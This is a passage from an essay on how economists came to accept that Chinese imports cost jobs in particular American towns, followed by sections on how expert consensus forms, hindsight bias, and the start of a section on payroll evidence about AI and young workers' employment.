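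The belief about the size of the effect was a reasonable reading of the 1980s, but the belief about mobility had much less support. Krugman (1995) remarked that studies of trade and wages had consistently assumed full employment. Studies that make this assumption cannot find that imports put people out of work. In the late 1990s, Blanchflower and Slaughter warned that the consensus "could be revised" because economists had relied so heavily on one model of trade.

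### Factory output without computers

When factory employment collapsed after 2000, economists who blamed technology often supported their view with an accounting identity:

gap in job growth = gap in output growth + gap in productivity growth

Between 1977 and 2016, employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly in manufacturing than in the private sector as a whole. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, calculated that manufacturing's slower output growth accounted for 15 per cent of this gap, and its faster growth in output per worker for 85 per cent. Factories seemed to be following farms, which had produced more and more food with fewer people.

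Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, then repeated the calculation without the makers of computers and electronics. They produce only about 13 per cent of manufacturing's value added, but leaving them out raised the share due to slow output growth to 61 per cent and cut the share due to productivity to 39 per cent. Between 1979 and 2000, factory output grew 97 per cent as fast as total private output. Without computers and electronics, it grew 45 per cent as fast, and it hardly grew at all from 2000 to 2016.

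A small industry can have this effect because of how statisticians measure its prices. If buyers will pay 15 per cent more for this year's computer than for last year's, statisticians count 100 new machines as 115 old ones. Conversable Economist (2012) quotes Houseman as saying that official computer prices had fallen by 21 per cent a year since the late 1990s, so one new computer might count as 13 of those made in 1998. A factory that assembled 1,000 computers every year with the same staff would have appeared to become 13 times as productive.

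Statisticians are right to count a better computer as more output, but economists were wrong to treat the resulting growth as a sign that machines had replaced people on the assembly line. A widely cited report from Ball State University attributed 3.9 million missing jobs in the computer industry between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth, although the industry had lost less than a fifth as many. Much of its production had moved to Asia.

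Imports can also raise measured productivity. Between 1997 and 2007 most of the large American factories that made wooden bedroom and dining furniture closed, because the work needs a lot of skilled labour and Asian factories could do it more cheaply. When the most labour-intensive plants close, the industry's average output per worker rises even if the remaining plants buy no new machines. One of the large plants that survived turned out to import all its wooden furniture from China.

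Houseman's result removes the main statistical support for the automation story, but it doesn't show that imports caused the job losses. Factory output can also grow slowly because customers want other things, so she turned to studies that tried to isolate each cause. The automation studies found that automation had changed factory work mainly in the 1980s, and that companies had too few robots in the 2000s to explain such a sudden fall in jobs. Houseman and Bartik had already published the finding about computers in *Measuring Manufacturing* (2014), but late in 2016 *The New York Times* was still telling readers that American manufacturing had not collapsed and that automation explained the missing jobs.

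### Comparing local areas

Nobody can rerun the 2000s without Chinese imports, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared places, much as Caprettini and Voth compared English parishes. They divided the mainland United States into 722 *commuting zones*, groups of counties within which most people live and work, and calculated how exposed each was to Chinese competition:

exposure of area i = Σ [(Lij ÷ Lj) × ΔMj] ÷ Li

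Lij is the number of people in area i who work in industry j, Lj is the number who work in that industry nationally, and Li is the number of workers in the area. ΔMj is the rise in American imports of that industry's goods from China. The formula allocates each industry's extra imports to areas in proportion to how many of its workers each has, adds up an area's amounts for all industries, and divides the total by Li. Economists call this a *shift-share design* because it combines local shares (the mix of industries) with national shifts (the changes in imports).

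Alder and Birch are two invented towns, each with 50,000 workers, of whom 6,000 work in factories. In Alder 5,000 make furniture and 1,000 process food, while in Birch 1,000 make furniture and 5,000 process food. Nationally, the furniture industry employs 100,000 people and food processing employs 200,000. Over ten years, furniture imports from China rise by $2 billion and food imports from China rise by $200 million.

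Alder has 5 per cent of the country's furniture workers, so its share of the extra furniture imports is $100 million. It has 0.5 per cent of the food workers, which adds $1 million. Its exposure is $101 million ÷ 50,000 = $2,020 per worker. Birch's is ($20 million + $5 million) ÷ 50,000 = $500 per worker. The two towns are equally industrial, but Alder is about four times as exposed.

Actual imports, however, are a poor measure of Chinese competition. If a housing boom makes Americans buy more furniture, imports rise and American furniture factories also stay busy, so simply comparing imports with jobs understates the harm. Autor and his co-authors therefore used an instrument, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil. They chose Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Spain. If Chinese furniture sold much better in all of them at once, the reason was probably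 something in China, where the end of central planning had made factories far more productive. They also used each area's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case companies had already begun to shrink because they expected Chinese competition.

In the simple comparison, an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker goes with a fall of 0.17 percentage points over ten years in the share of working-age people who have factory jobs. With the instrument, the fall is 0.596 points. If Alder and Birch each have 80,000 working-age people, the larger figure implies that Alder's share falls 0.596 × 1.52 = 0.91 points more than Birch's, a difference of about 725 factory jobs.

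The design can also separate the effects of trade and technology, because the two affected different places. The researchers measured the share of workers in each area who did routine work that computers could take over. Where that share was one percentage point higher, factory employment fell by about a quarter of a point more, so technology was destroying jobs too. But accounting for routine work did not reduce the estimated effect of imports.

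They also checked whether the exposed areas had been in decline before China's exports grew. In the 1970s the areas that would later be most exposed gained factory jobs relative to the others, and in the 1980s there was little difference. This is good evidence that the later losses weren't just the continuation of a long decline. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without Chinese competition, since many of these areas had attracted low-wage industries from the North, and those industries might have moved on to Mexico or Vietnam if China had stayed closed.

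A technology that weakened labour-intensive industries in every rich country would have increased Chinese imports in all of them at once, and estimates based on the instrument would have wrongly attributed its effects to Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule this out. They thought it unlikely to be the main explanation because productivity in Chinese factories had grown by 8 per cent a year between 1998 and 2007, about twice the American rate.

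### What happened in the exposed areas

Imports from China rose by $1,140 per American worker in the 1990s and by another $1,839 between 2000 and 2007. Autor and his co-authors estimated that each additional $1,000 per worker reduced the share of working-age people employed in factories by 0.596 percentage points, which implies falls of 0.68 and 1.10 points. The actual falls were 2.07 and 2.00 points, so imports would explain 44 per cent of the decline over the whole period. They preferred a more cautious figure of 21 per cent, or 1.53 million jobs, because they estimated that only 48 per cent of the variation in imports came from changes in China.

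The finding that most upset the older consensus was that workers generally did not move to other jobs or other areas. For each $1,000 of exposure, the share of working-age people with any job fell by 0.77 points, more than the fall in factory employment. The population of the exposed areas hardly changed. About a quarter of the extra people without work were looking for a job, and the rest had left the labour force.

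For each $1,000 rise in Chinese imports per worker, average weekly pay in an area fell by about 0.8 per cent. Pay fell in jobs outside the factories, because laid-off workers were competing for jobs in local shops and services that now had fewer customers. About one in ten of those who lost work went on to disability benefits. Disability payments in exposed areas rose more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

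These results ran only to 2007, so the economists of 2000 could still have answered that adjustment takes time. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed the same areas to 2019. China's share of American manufacturing imports stopped rising around 2010, at about 23 per cent, so the data cover nearly a decade after the shock levelled off. Factory employment in the exposed areas had still not recovered. By 2019 competition from China had lowered it by 1.54 percentage points of the working-age population, 55 per cent of the actual fall, and people leaving work altogether accounted for 86 per cent of that loss. Only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 had moved away in noticeable numbers.

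Areas with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst. That pattern suggests some reasons for the slow recovery, though the study did not claim to have found a single cause.

### From local losses to national totals

Comparing commuting zones, like comparing Ada's town with its neighbour, can't show how many jobs the whole country lost. Suppose cheap Chinese parts allowed other companies in each of Alder and Birch to hire 300 more people. The difference between the towns would still be about 725 jobs, so the comparison wouldn't show the extra 300. The percentages of the national decline in the last few paragraphs all depend on the assumption that such effects, common to every area, were zero.

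*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates the national total in two ways. It compares employment across industries nationwide from 1991 to 2011, and it uses local areas to capture effects on spending. The calculation includes supply chains because a furniture factory that closes also stops buying timber, glue and electricity. The table compares these figures with two others, one of them from a model of the whole economy by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro.

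| Estimate | Period | Jobs lost | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, cautious version | 1990–2007 | 1.53 million | Factory jobs, by comparing areas |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, direct effect | 1999–2011 | 560,000 | Factory jobs in industries competing with Chinese goods |
| The same, with supply chains | 1999–2011 | 985,000 | All factory jobs |
| The same, with supply chains | 1999–2011 | 1.98 million | All jobs |
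| The same, by comparing areas | 1999–2011 | 2.4 million | All jobs, including effects on local spending |
| Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro | 2000–2007 | 550,000 | Factory jobs, in a model where workers can move |

Factory employment fell by 5.8 million between 1999 and 2011, so 985,000 is about 17 per cent of the decline. The largest figure is the least certain, since it includes indirect losses within each area but misses gains or losses spread across the whole country. Acemoglu and his co-authors treated the industry figures as a lower bound because they found no sign that other local employers added jobs to offset the losses. That inference is fair for the 2000s, but it would fail if trade had created jobs elsewhere in the country, which a comparison of areas cannot detect.

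Caliendo and Parro later reviewed the whole literature and concluded that China was not the main cause of the decline in factory employment. Their conclusion is consistent with the China shock and with every estimate in the table, since each attributes less than half of the national decline to China.

Krugman argued in a blog post, *Trade and Manufacturing Employment*, that much of the apparent dispute came from people answering two different questions. Manufacturing's share of all jobs fell from about a quarter in 1970 to 9 per cent in 2015, and trade explains little of that. A loss of a million jobs is only about 0.7 per cent of American employment, but it is a much larger share of the fall in factory jobs after 2000, and a larger share still in the towns that made furniture or shoes.

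Households everywhere gained from cheaper goods, and exporters gained customers. Economic models that weigh these gains against the losses generally find that trade with China made the United States slightly richer overall. Autor and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that these models predict only about a quarter of the income difference their own research had found between exposed and unexposed areas. Even using high estimates of shoppers' savings, they found that average real income had fallen in a substantial number of areas.

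### Statistical objections

Shift-share studies were already common when econometricians looked closely at what they require. One problem is that a change in fashion or timber prices, like Chinese competition, can affect furniture towns a thousand miles apart, so treating each town as a separate piece of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. When econometricians tried such designs on random, made-up shocks, the usual tests found an "effect" much more often than the one time in twenty that they should.

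The other problem is which part of the formula must be free of outside influences. If it is the shares, furniture towns must have had no other reason to do badly, which is hard to believe. If it is the shifts, it is enough that China did not gain most in industries that were going to shrink in America anyway. Autor and colleagues relied on the shifts. They recalculated the uncertainty with the new methods and reported that their main conclusions about local employment stood. The objection therefore leaves the finding in place but makes its exact size less certain.

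Nicholas Bloom, Kyle Handley, André Kurmann and Philip Luck raised a more substantive objection, using confidential census records of individual workplaces. They found that exposed areas had swapped factory jobs for service jobs, mostly within the same companies. A firm might stop making shoes and instead employ people to design, import and distribute them. The swap was large in areas with many graduates, such as much of the West Coast, and small in much of the Midwest and South. If they are right, the Midwest and South did lose jobs, but the national loss was smaller than the local studies imply.

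### Places and people

Studies disagree about reallocation partly because they track different things. Most track areas, and an area can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) uses government earnings records to follow both areas and workers between 2000 and 2019.

They found that by 2013 new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for all the lost factory jobs in the exposed areas, and after that total employment grew faster there than elsewhere. The growth came mainly from shops, health care and schools. About two-thirds of it was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of American earnings. The share of people in work stayed low because the population grew even faster than employment.

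Most of the new jobs went to new workers, including many who had been under 18 in 2000 and immigrants taking their first American job. Women, college graduates and Hispanic Americans were heavily represented. Few of the people who had worked in the factories in 2000 moved to other kinds of work. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, though their pay grew more slowly than that of similar workers elsewhere, and some stopped working. They also became less likely to leave the area, the opposite of what economists had expected. Employers cut their workforces largely by not replacing those who retired, and a drop in young recruits accounts for 56 per cent of the fall in factory employment.

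In 2019, a fifty-year-old man in a furniture town could therefore be right that trade had ruined his prospects, even though an economist could correctly conclude from local payrolls that the town had adjusted.

The same essay puts the national loss at 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 and calls this about a quarter of the decline. These figures are inconsistent, because factory employment fell by 3.4 million in those years, and a quarter of that is about 850,000. The 1.5 million figure matches the authors' 2013 estimate for the longer period from 1990, so a quarter is the safer estimate for 2000 to 2007.

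### What economists missed

Opinion shifted over several years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson released *The China Syndrome*, the first commuting-zone study, as a working paper in 2012. In 2014 the blog Marginal Revolution told its readers, many of them economists, that the evidence was "piling up" (*Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*). By 2016 Autor, Dorn and Hanson wrote in a review that China had overturned much of what economists believed about trade and jobs.

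In a 2018 paper, "Globalization: What Did We Miss?", Krugman looked back at the 1990s research on trade. He thought the estimates from that decade had been reasonable for the trade of the time, but imports from poor countries later grew far beyond what they covered. He also admitted that he and others had focused on how trade affected broad classes of workers, such as everyone without a degree, and had paid too little attention to particular industries and towns.

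His account is fair about the forecasts, because few people foresaw China's rise. In 1989 *The Wall Street Journal* predicted that Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe would lead growth over the next 25 years and that China would be among the laggards. His account is a less convincing excuse for what happened after 2000. China's share of all the goods Americans bought rose from 0.6 per cent in 1991 to 4.6 per cent in 2007, and although anyone could have seen this in the trade figures, many economists kept the conclusion they had reached when the share was small.

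Workers who blamed imports judged the causes of job losses in their own towns more accurately than economists had. They were less accurate about the country as a whole, where most of the lost factory jobs had other causes, and some of those who blamed China had lost their own jobs for other reasons.

### Trade policy and the tariffs of 2018–19

If imports destroyed jobs, whether blocking them would bring the jobs back depends on what made the imports grow. Autor and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to reform inside China, which American policy did not control. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott stressed Congress's decision in late 2000 to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. As Houseman recounts, the United States had charged these low rates since 1980, but there was always a risk that they would jump. After the decision, the industries where the possible jump had been largest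 lost the most jobs.

Their explanation makes trade and technology hard to separate as causes. Once the risk was gone, American companies had more reason to move production to China, and Chinese companies had more reason to build factories for the American market. The new competition also pushed some American manufacturers to buy labour-saving machines. A worker whom such a machine replaced in 2003 lost the job to both trade and technology, and no study can determine how much each contributed.

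In 2018 and 2019 President Donald Trump raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from about 3 per cent to about 20 per cent, and China and other countries retaliated. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared industries that the tariffs affected to different degrees. They found that protection from imports raised factory employment slightly, but that the higher cost of imported parts and materials, together with foreign retaliation, reduced it by more. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck again compared commuting zones. They found that the tariffs neither raised nor lowered employment in the protected industries, and that retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Federal payments to farmers offset only part of that loss.

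The tariffs' failure to bring back factory jobs is weak evidence against the China shock, because removing the cause of a loss doesn't always undo it. Houseman reports Douglas Campbell's estimate that the strong dollar of the early 2000s eliminated 1.5 million factory jobs. The jobs did not return when the dollar fell, because companies had already paid for factories and suppliers abroad, and those factories had become better at the work. The 2018 tariffs faced the same obstacle, and buyers could also turn to Vietnam or Mexico. The pandemic began only two years later, which is a short time to rebuild an industry.

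The episode is better evidence about the remedy. People who wanted tariffs were partly right about why the jobs had gone, but this did not help them get the jobs back. Autor and colleagues wrote that few economists would read their results as a case for trade protection. They concluded instead that existing policies had failed to shield workers from losses that were concentrated in a few places and lasted for decades.

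## How long agreement took and which judgements survived

In the early 2000s, factory workers blamed Chinese imports for lost jobs, but economists did not widely accept until around 2016 that the workers had been right in many towns. Agreement still came faster than in the dispute over British wages during industrialisation, which remains unresolved 181 years after Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England*.

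The table gives three dates for each dispute: when a contemporary first stated the view that later prevailed, when somebody first measured it well enough to test it, and when most specialists accepted it. The acceptance dates are the least certain. The date for China, for example, relies on a review by the economists whose research had changed opinion.

| View that prevailed | First stated | First measured | Accepted | Since then |
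|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pay bought little more for decades while output per worker rose | 1845, Engels | 1998, Feinstein | Only in part | Never closed |
| Hardship and new or altered machines together caused the Luddite attacks | 1812, Byron | Never for 1812; 2020 for the riots of 1830 | After 1979 | Closed on causes, open on political aims |
| The power loom was ending handloom weaving | 1827, Emigration Committee | 1910, Wood | No clear date; the trade had nearly gone by 1850 | Closed, except on why pay fell before 1820 |
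| Weak demand caused high American unemployment after 1957 | By 1963, Council of Economic Advisers | 1965–66 | 1966 | Skills question reopened in the 1970s |
| Computers were too small a part of the economy to raise growth much before 1995 | 1994, Oliner and Sichel | 1994 | Late 1990s | Wider paradox reopened after 2004 |
| American productivity growth had sped up | 1995, Greenspan, after a false start in 1992 | 1998–2000 | About 2000 | Closed; the faster growth ended around 2004 |
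| Chinese imports did lasting harm to particular American towns | Early 2000s, factory workers | 2012, Autor, Dorn and Hanson | About 2016 | Closed on towns, open on the national total |

The longest delays in reaching agreement came before anyone had measurements. Feinstein's wage index appeared 153 years after Engels's book, and Wood's figures on weavers came 83 years after the Emigration Committee explained what was happening to them. In the American cases, specialists agreed within about five years of the first good measurement.

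This pattern is partly circular, because people tend to call a measurement adequate once it has persuaded the specialists. Specialists can also agree too early, as economists did over the 1961 study of American unemployment and, by 2000, over trade and factory jobs. Anyone compiling this table in 2005 would have recorded the trade dispute as settled against the workers.

### Right, wrong and unsettled

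The next table shows how eight diagnoses made at the time scored on the five judgements. Each score compares what the person or group claimed with the later consensus, as far as that consensus settles the question.

| Diagnosis | Fact | Cause | Mechanism | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels on British wages | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Wrong | Unsettled |
| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Right | Unsettled | Right | Right | Wrong |
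| Emigration Committee on the weavers, 1827 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Unsettled |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1963 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Unsettled |
| "The Triple Revolution", 1964 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Unsettled |
| Paul David on computers, about 1990 | Right | Unsettled | Unsettled | Right | None offered |
| Economists who blamed automation for factory job losses, 2000s | Right | Unsettled | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
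| Factory workers who blamed China, 2000s | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

Several of these marks could reasonably be different. Marx and Engels are marked "unsettled" on the fact because estimates of wage growth still differ widely. They are marked "unsettled" on the mechanism because profits seem to have grown mostly at the landlords' expense, but the capital-shortage account still has defenders. The croppers are marked "unsettled" on the cause because the slump was one reason masters bought shearing frames. Their remedy was wrong because breaking frames cleared the small workshops and left the large mills standing. The Emigration Committee's remedy is unsettled because Parliament never tried it.

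The verdict on the Council's tax cut is unsettled because war spending and the draft began to lower unemployment before anyone could observe the tax cut's full effect. "The Triple Revolution" was wrong about why people lacked work, but it recommended an income guarantee, and so did the commission that rejected its diagnosis. David is rated "right" on duration because faster growth did arrive, though he had warned that his analogy could not predict when, and the growth lasted only about ten years.

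The economists of the 2000s were wrong about the mechanism, because much of the productivity growth they cited came from how statisticians count improvements in computers. Whether they were right about the cause is unsettled, because Chinese imports explain only about a quarter of the lost factory jobs and nobody has convincingly divided up the rest. Judging by the evidence from 2018 and 2019, they were right to doubt tariffs. The workers were right about the cause in their own towns, which most of them were talking about, but would have been wrong if they had made the same claim about the whole country.

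Almost all of the eight were right about the fact, but only one had a remedy that later evidence supports. The eight are not a random sample, so these counts are not success rates. In the last two rows, the economists understood the job losses less well than the workers did but gave better advice about tariffs, which suggests that a correct diagnosis does not necessarily lead to a correct policy.

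### What sped agreement up

The two sides agreed most quickly after the American tax cut of 1964 tested their views, because both had said beforehand what they expected. The question was politically heated, but even the commission's union members signed its report.

A new method changed opinion in the China case. Trade and employment figures for the 1990s had been available for years before Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared commuting zones. Revised output figures persuaded forecasters in 2000 that American productivity growth had risen, but better figures for British wages and output have not settled the British dispute.

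Low political stakes seem to do less to produce agreement than one might expect. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, examined a panel of prominent American economists' answers to 80 questions up to October 2012. The panel split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure when asked whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly raise American exports, a question with no obvious partisan divide. Agreement depended instead on how much research existed. Compared with a question that nobody had studied, a large academic literature lowered the share of "uncertain" answers by 25 percentage points and the share of answers opposing the majority by 8 points. Across all questions, these shares averaged 24.5 and 6 per cent.

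They also tested whether economists fall into camps by university, generation or sex, and found no such camps. This counts against the idea that a consensus changes mainly because older economists retire, though a single-year survey is a poor test of that.

Gordon and Dahl's finding of broad agreement depends on a generous definition of consensus. One question was whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1 per cent in 2012. Gordon and Dahl counted the answers as consensus because nobody agreed, although 54 per cent disagreed and 41 per cent were uncertain. If every answer other than the most common one counts as disagreement, the overall rate of disagreement is 30 per cent. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* also objects that 41 hand-picked panellists cannot represent the profession.

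### Measuring agreement

Surveys of ordinary economists avoid that objection. Researchers have put similar lists of statements to members of the American Economic Association about once a decade since 1976. The 2020 round, which Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) report in *Consensus among economists 2020*, drew more than 1,400 usable responses. Members could agree, agree with a proviso, or disagree. The researchers measured the spread of answers with an index:

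ε = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ 3

Here p is the share choosing each answer. The index is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the three answers are equally common. A score of 0.80 or lower counts as consensus, so a split of 70, 15 and 15 per cent (0.75) qualifies, but a split of 65, 20 and 15 (0.81) does not. To count as "strong" consensus, a statement must also have at least 67 per cent on one side and pass a statistical test against an even three-way split.

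Strong consensus has become more common. Of the 22 statements that appeared in all four rounds since 1990, two met the standard for strong consensus in 1990 and seven met it in 2020. But opinion on particular statements changed a good deal.

| Statement | 1990 | 2000 | 2011 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare | 95 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| A minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 82 | 73 | 74 | 65 |
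| A large trade deficit harms the economy | 67 | 51 | 63 | 35 |
| Rising American inequality is due mainly to the global economy | – | 25 | 41 | 36 |

The figures are the percentages who agreed, including those who agreed with a proviso. The majority view on trade deficits reversed in nine years. Opinion on tariffs did not change, even though the China research changed what many economists thought about the losers from trade. The share blaming globalisation for inequality was higher in 2011, before that research appeared, than in 2020. This is consistent with the findings about furniture towns, because the statement is about the whole country. Since opinion on some questions changed, scoring contemporaries against the consensus of 2011 would sometimes give the opposite result from scoring them against the consensus of 2020.

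Surveys of this kind began too late to show when most of the historical disputes were settled. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a method that needs no survey. They treat the papers on a question as a network linked by citations and look for groups of papers that mostly cite one another. Modularity measures how strongly the network divides into such groups. It is the share of citations that stay inside a group minus the share expected by chance. Suppose two equal camps make 100 citations, of which about 50 would stay inside a camp by chance. If 90 do, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If the camps start citing each other more and only 55 stay inside, it falls to 0.05.

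Shwed and Bearman found that these divisions lost importance as scientists settled questions such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer. Research on climate change moved in a spiral, with each answer quickly raising new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism stayed flat because scientists were answering critics from outside the field.

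Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats citations as support and a lack of citations as disagreement, when some citations are hostile. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that sorting friendly from hostile citations would take expert judgement, which the method was designed to avoid. The objection seems to matter most in economics, where rivals cite each other constantly. A citation map would show Crafts and Allen as close colleagues. The method also detects only that scientists are no longer divided into camps, and by 2000 economists largely agreed about trade.

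### Famous disputes and lucky voices

Cases become famous partly because people got them wrong. Suppose contemporaries judge 80 out of 100 transitions correctly. If historians write about 15 of the 20 misjudged transitions and 5 of the other 80, then three-quarters of the famous cases are misjudgements, compared with one-fifth of all transitions. The American dispute of the 1960s partly offsets this bias, since few people remember it and the official diagnosis held up well, but it is only one case.

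Stories about vindicated outsiders have a similar bias, and retelling can make it worse. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists said to have been ridiculed and later vindicated, and was not much impressed by its claims.

When many people are offering diagnoses, finding one who was right proves little. If each of the five judgements has three possible answers, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible diagnoses. If 500 people choose at random, the chance that at least one gets all five right is 1 − (242 ÷ 243)⁵⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. The first column of dates in the opening table therefore shows when an idea was available, but not that a minister or a central banker should have believed it.

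Whether contemporaries should have believed these judgements depends on the evidence they had at the time. A reader of Engels in 1845 had no national wage figures to check his claim against. Greenspan's colleagues had fair grounds for doubting him in 1996, given his earlier false start.

Parliament was better placed to judge what was happening to the weavers. The Emigration Committee had named a mechanism that a count of power looms could have confirmed, and mills were installing the looms by the thousand. Economists studying trade also had less excuse than most for their delay, which came mostly from a lack of interest in the question. Several years before 2012, they had everything they needed for a first comparison of towns, including a method long used for other questions.

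### Descriptions that have to wait

Better evidence would not have helped with every judgement. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that some true descriptions of an event are unavailable when it happens. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that occurs, including people's thoughts, and writes it down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody yet knew the war would last thirty years. Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences. As Haddock explains in *Danto's Dialectic*, they refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one.

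"Engels' pause" is a description of this kind, because "pause" implies that wages later rose. An observer in 1820 with perfect statistics could have reported that wages had hardly grown for forty years, but not that they had paused. Carlyle's complaint about missing wage figures was different, because a good statistical office could have supplied them.

Danto accepted that contemporaries can describe what is under way. A person can truly be writing a book that never gets finished, and Haddock adds that a tree can be falling even if somebody catches it. Likewise, "handloom weaving is dying" could have been true in 1827 even if something had later saved the trade. Danto's argument therefore limits judgements about duration far more than judgements about fact or mechanism.

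*What did Danto show?* (2026) points out that a description can also be unavailable because nobody has the concept yet. In 1831 Darwin walked through a glacial valley in Wales without noticing the scored rocks and moraines, because he was looking for fossils and did not yet think in terms of glaciers. The prices and wages that Crafts used existed in the 1840s, but a GDP deflator did not. The same paper argues that this has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that unsettled matters must wait and that new ideas may change the picture. That seems right for scholars, who can wait, but a knitter choosing his son's trade in 1812 had to act on a guess about duration, and further inquiry that year would not have replaced the guess.

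### What diplomats thought would matter

Risi, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested Danto's claim on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and the State Department exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 per cent, for the official record of American foreign policy. The diplomats had not rated their cables directly, so historians on the research team built a score from 22 markings, such as a cable's secrecy level and whether it was meant for the president or the secretary of state. They treated the score as the writer's view of the cable's importance.

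The score was informative. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables were about major events such as the Iranian Revolution. When the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the score separated the two groups well, with a rating of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means finding every chosen cable with no false alarms. In the full collection, where the other cables outnumbered the chosen ones by 1,132 to 1, its rating fell to 0.05.

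The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the text and markings of the cables from 1973 to 1978 and on the historians' choices for those years. They tested both approaches on the 1979 cables, of which the historians had chosen 168.

| | Cables flagged as historic | Correctly flagged | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

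The historians chose only 2.2 per cent of the cables flagged by the diplomats' score, though that is still about 42 times the rate for a cable picked at random. The model did better, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. It was probably better than the table suggests, because 83 of its 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as cables the historians did choose.

One of the chosen cables that the model scored lowest was about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It was labelled administrative and had no secrecy marking, and it became historic because of what happened to gay rights afterwards. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw "a kind of narcissism of the present" in people's readiness to call events historic.

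The study is about judging what will matter, and a person can get that wrong and still be right about why a mill closed. It does bear on the judgement of fact in a transition, where people have to pick out one lasting change from many that look just as urgent.

### Knowing how it ended

People who assess past judgements already know the outcome, and this affects their assessment. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975), students read a short account of the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent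 among those told no result. Across several stories, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought had mattered. Those who read that the British won rated it as highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won gave this fact much less weight. Similarly, someone who knows that the power loom replaced the handloom will find the Emigration Committee's report of 1827 obviously perceptive, and will hardly notice the contrary report that the investigator Hickson made in 1840.

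It can be reasonable to judge an outcome likelier after learning that it happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing two red and two blue balls from an urn whose mix is unknown. If the next ball is blue, blue was probably likelier than it had seemed. Fischhoff found stronger evidence of error when he told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

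More than 800 papers have dealt with hindsight bias, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), but replications of the original study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect in 2021, and two less prominent ones in 2024 and 2025 found little or no effect. The bias probably exists in general, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

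The best protection against hindsight is to judge people on what they could see at the time. The productivity forecasters of the 1990s look inattentive against the revised figures but reasonable against those published each January.

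## Is AI reducing jobs for young workers? The dispute of 2022-2026

The dispute over AI and jobs is unresolved, so hindsight cannot distort anyone's view of it. It began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next three years, young Americans found it harder to get a first job. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, 2026) reports that recent graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers overall, and that many of them blame AI. Economists have better data than anyone had in the earlier cases, but they still disagree, mostly about the cause.

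### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, and two Stanford colleagues first published an analysis of these records in August 2025. The current version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026.

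Payroll records contain a worker's age, pay and job title, but they don't show whether AI does any of the work. The researchers therefore gave each occupation an *AI exposure* score, an estimate of how much of its work a language model could do. An occupation can score high even if nobody in it uses AI. Most of the scores came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated the tasks in each occupation. The researchers then divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software development ranks high, and cleaning and manual labour rank low.

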